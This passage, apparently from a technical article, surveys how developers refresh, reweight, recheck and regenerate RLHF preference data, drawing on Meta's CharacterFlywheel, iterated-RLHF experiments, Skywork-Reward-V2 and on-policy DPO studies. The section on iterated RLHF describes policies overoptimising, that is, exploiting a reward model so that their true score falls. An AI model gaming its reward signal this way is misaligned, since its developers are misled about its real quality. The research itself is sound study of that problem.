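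A company with its own users can collect data faster. Meta built 15 versions of its CharacterFlywheel chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, and each public release brought in new conversations. Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicates, limited any one character to 3% of the sample, and drew at least 10% of it from the first turns of conversations. They also discarded pairs whose responses differed too much in length or emoji count, to keep the reward model from relying on either. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement.

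This record doesn't show how much the fresh comparisons contributed, because Meta also changed the product and the training method. Meta's one controlled test of freshness varied the prompts for reinforcement learning, not the labels. Recent prompts produced 10.6% more depth of engagement than older ones. That is a good reason to refresh prompts, which requires no annotators, but it doesn't show how much new labels help.

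### Keeping the old pairs

When a new batch arrives, a developer can train the reward model on that batch alone or add it to everything collected before. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared these options over four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labellers. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on one of three sets:

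- the latest 1,000 pairs
- all pairs from every round so far
- a sample from every round, with 1,000 pairs in total

They used each reward model to train a policy with 410 million parameters, which restarted from the same imitation-trained model in every round.

Training on all the pairs gave the best policies from the second round onwards. But by the fourth round this option had 4,000 pairs and the other two had 1,000 each, so its advantage may come from the amount of data alone. It is fairer to compare the two sets of 1,000. The mixed sample, about three-quarters of which was old, did slightly better than the latest pairs, so old pairs were about as useful as new ones in this experiment. One likely reason is that each policy started again from the same point, so during training it produced responses like those in the early rounds.

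All three options were far better than stopping after one round. With a single round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, while the scores of fourth-round policies stayed above zero. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous policy instead of restarting. This saves compute, but a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model rarely recovered under the next. On average, its true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final parameters worked better, though it did not fix the worst cases.

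A developer could also keep the old reward models instead of the old data. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far was no better than using the latest one. When each had 160 million, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as training on all the data, but every reward model then has to score every response.

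These models are tiny by current standards. The simulated labeller's preferences also never change, so the experiment can show whether old responses do harm but can't test the effect of outdated preferences.

Meta kept open datasets in the training mixture for Llama 2's reward models because it saw no harm from them. In CharacterFlywheel, adding new batches likewise barely changed the reward model's accuracy on old ones. Discarding older data did cause a problem when Meta trained the policy. The third version of Llama 2's chat model imitated only the best responses from the second version, and it became worse at writing poems that rhyme. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

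### Reweighting old pairs

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a correction that needs no new responses or labels. Because a reward model is most accurate on the kinds of response that fill its training data, the correction gives more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be likelier to write:

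1. Train a reward model on the original pairs in the usual way, and use it to train the policy until the policy stops improving.
2. For each original pair, calculate how likely the current policy and the starting model are to write each response.
3. Turn these probabilities into a weight for the pair.
4. Retrain the reward model on the weighted pairs.
5. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting model. Then repeat from the second step.

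With π for the current policy and π₀ for the starting model, the weight and the new loss are

weight = [ π(chosen | x) × π(rejected | x) ] / [ π₀(chosen | x) × π₀(rejected | x) ]

loss = average over the original pairs of weight × −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

On average, this weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on pairs that the current policy would write. Statisticians call the technique importance weighting.

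Suppose a dataset has 90 pairs of short responses in which the longer one won, and 10 pairs of long responses in which the shorter one won. Without weights, a very simple reward model that can learn only one rule about length learns that longer is better. Now suppose the policy starts writing longer responses, so that each short response is 0.3 times as likely as before and each long one is three times as likely. Each pair of short responses then gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and each pair of long responses gets a weight of 3 × 3 = 9. The 90 short pairs now count for 8.1 in total and the 10 long pairs for 90, so the reward model learns that shorter is better, which is the right rule for a policy whose responses are already too long.

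Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chat requests. They used a large reward model to supply the labels and to measure how often each policy's responses beat the reference responses in the dataset.

| Task and model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reward model retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
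| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, and they also appeared when the language model GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging. But the weights may not be the main cause. In a separate set of single runs with Pythia 1B, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Changing only the KL penalty's reference point, while keeping the original reward model, raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the full improvement. Retraining the reward model once added a further 1.1 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

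The weights could hardly have had a much larger effect, because the researchers made them nearly equal. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the raw weights vary enormously and a few pairs would dominate the training. To prevent this, the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one billion into 1.02. In the example above, 0.09 and 9 become 0.998 and 1.002, so the reward model again learns to prefer longer responses.

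The method also needs the probability the original model gave each response. A developer who collected the data has these probabilities, but nobody can calculate them for a dataset such as UltraFeedback, which includes responses from proprietary models. Weighted preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, avoids the problem by using only the current policy's probabilities. In the same experiments, it did one to three points better than ordinary DPO on summaries with three of the four models, but worse on chat with both models.

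Weighting cannot add information that is missing from the data. If annotators never saw a response with some new fault, the dataset has no pair showing that fault to weight more heavily. And if people's opinions have changed, weighting gives some of the outdated labels more influence.

### Rechecking public pairs

Public datasets contain tens of millions of preference pairs, many with unreliable labels from AI judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the company Skywork gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million of them after two stages of checking.

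People took part only in the first stage, which ended with about a million pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to judge that pair's responses. Annotators used the notes to check a small set of labels. They had to search the web for facts and have an AI assistant run any code, but they made the final decision. AI judges labelled a larger set, which the team used to train a reward model.

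The team then tested the reward model on the pairs that people had checked, and looked for unchecked pairs similar to those it got wrong. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice, the number of similar pairs to retrieve was

8, if p is 0.5 or less

8 × (1 − p), rounded up, otherwise

Each mistake brought in eight new pairs, a correct answer with low confidence (p = 0.6) brought in four, and one with high confidence (p = 0.9) brought in one. AI judges labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team repeated this cycle eight times.

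The second stage was automatic. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the pair unchanged. Otherwise, AI judges decided. A further filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, and kept a pair if its label agreed with this second model and with either the AI judges or the first reward model.

The team measured what each part contributed by repeating the first cycle with parts left out and averaging the results over several benchmarks. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the judges similar human-checked pairs added another 0.9 points. Filtering by people raised the average by 2.3 points.

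The human contribution depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| The AI-written notes as well | 72.1 |
| The notes, web search and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The first gain, 0.4 points, is smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the sets of pairs that the annotators received. Most of the improvement came with the tools. Several benchmarks test factual or technical correctness, so they may reward this kind of checking more than users would.

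In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs failed to improve on the starting reward model, while adding checked pairs kept raising the score. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a reward model with eight billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Discarded pairs also helped. When the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and added them to the training data, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

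This method's second stage keeps labels that already match the reward model's predictions, so it can miss mistakes that the labels and the model share, such as a preference for long answers. The method also works only with existing responses, which may be much worse than those a current policy writes.

### New responses to old prompts

If the prompts are still good but the responses are outdated, a developer can have current models answer the prompts again. Melikidze and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback and got better results than with the original responses. The cost depends mostly on who judges the new responses. An AI judge or an existing reward model is cheap, but its mistakes end up in the new labels.

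Meta did something similar with recent prompts for every version of CharacterFlywheel. For each prompt, Nie and colleagues picked the most suitable model from a pool and had it write several responses. They kept the highest-scoring response if its score passed a fixed threshold, then trained the next version to imitate the responses they had kept. Meta released only the 70-billion-parameter versions, but the pool also included versions with 405 billion parameters, so the smaller model could learn from a larger one. Since scores are not comparable between prompts, the fixed threshold may have removed some prompts with good responses.

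### Whether on-policy data is always best

Researchers disagree about whether a policy learns best from its own responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) argued that it does. They compared two versions of a close relative of DPO. In the offline version, the policy learned from the responses recorded in a dataset. In the online version, it kept generating new responses, and a preference model trained on the same dataset picked the better one, so both versions relied on the same original labels.

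The online version did better on all four datasets Tang and colleagues tried, which covered summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness. It usually produced better responses at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were higher, even though the researchers had tuned the offline version more. They then tested possible explanations for the gap. Neither the variety nor the quality of the recorded responses explained it convincingly, and larger policies didn't close it. The offline policies were better at recognising which of two responses was preferred, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training improved when the recorded responses came from a model close to the starting policy.

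Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, limit this advice to cases where the starting model rarely writes the best responses. They found that in these cases a policy benefits from learning on its own responses, and can move towards the best ones in steps by repeatedly writing and learning. If the starting model already writes the best responses often, a fixed dataset can be enough.

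The main evidence on the other side comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained three models with two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback's existing responses or the model's own responses to the same prompts. One automatic preference model labelled all the pairs, so a change of labeller could not explain any difference in results. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

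| Responses used in training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then existing | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which had already been trained extensively as an assistant, always gained more from its own responses than from the existing ones. Phi-2, the weakest of the three models, always did better with the existing responses. Zephyr, which had been trained only by imitation, needed the existing responses first and then its own.

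Sun and colleagues explain this as two stages. A weak model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and a stronger one then needs good responses to refine what it does. They checked this by training Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, and UltraFeedback's raised it by 12.7. In the second round, after training on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more of UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Another model's good responses therefore gave much of the second-round benefit of on-policy data.

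They also offer a simple test for choosing between the two sources without human labels or a training run. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the policy's responses with two existing ones. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the test favors training on them; otherwise, it favors the existing ones. Llama 3's responses won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of training on the existing responses, Zephyr's won 66%. Across five models, the test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases, although for the weakest models the two sources often differed by less than two points.

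This seems to contradict Tajwar and colleagues. By their reasoning, a weak model should gain the most from on-policy data because it rarely writes good responses. The results may differ because of how often the policy writes new responses. Sun and colleagues had each model write one batch per round, and a weak model's batch contains few good responses. A policy that writes new responses throughout training can build on each small improvement. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that a developer with a weak model and a small computing budget should start with existing data.

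All of these experiments concern the responses a policy learns from, and an automatic judge supplied the labels. They don't show whether people need to judge the current policy's responses before a developer trains a reward model. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model helped a policy less when the two came from different base models, but they didn't vary the age of the responses. The best evidence for collecting fresh human labels is still the poor accuracy of Meta's older reward models on its later batches.

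### Checkable answers and written criteria

For some tasks, developers can now use automatic checks as rewards instead of preference labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that this is increasingly common for mathematics and code.

The same checks can produce preference pairs without a judge. In mathematics, a correct solution becomes the chosen response and an incorrect one the rejected response. For instruction following, Lambert's example is a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with g. A developer asks a model for the poem twice, once with the rule and once without it, then pairs both answers with the prompt that includes the rule. The answer that obeys the rule becomes the chosen response.

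Changing tastes don't affect these labels, but the prompts can still become too easy. The checks also don't measure whether a correct explanation is clear or a story is worth reading.

A rubric is a written list of what a good response should contain, and an AI judge checks the response against each item. A rubric for a question about a medicine might require the correct dose, the main side effects and advice on when to see a doctor. If expectations change, the developer can edit the list instead of relabelling thousands of pairs. But the list still reflects somebody's preferences, and the judge can misapply it.

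*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports RewardBench 2 results in which rubrics did not clearly outperform preference data. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge that uses written criteria, scored 82.1%, while Skywork's eight-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.1%. LMUnit was better on factuality (87.2% to 84.6%) but much worse on precise instructions (54.4% to 66.2%). Yue and colleagues later got a slightly better result with a written guide, but they had developed the guide on part of the same benchmark, so their result doesn't settle which approach is better.

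### Human preferences in 2026

Human comparisons are still used where no check exists. In their March 2026 account of CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues call the preferences of trained annotators their primary reward signal. They also tried to learn from user behavior, using models that predicted five reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs up, a thumbs down, and written feedback. These signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta used only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs up, and only to select responses for the model to imitate.

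Engagement is an unusual goal, so this is weak evidence of how developers train general assistants. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Outside preference data, human work now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how they collected it. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections.
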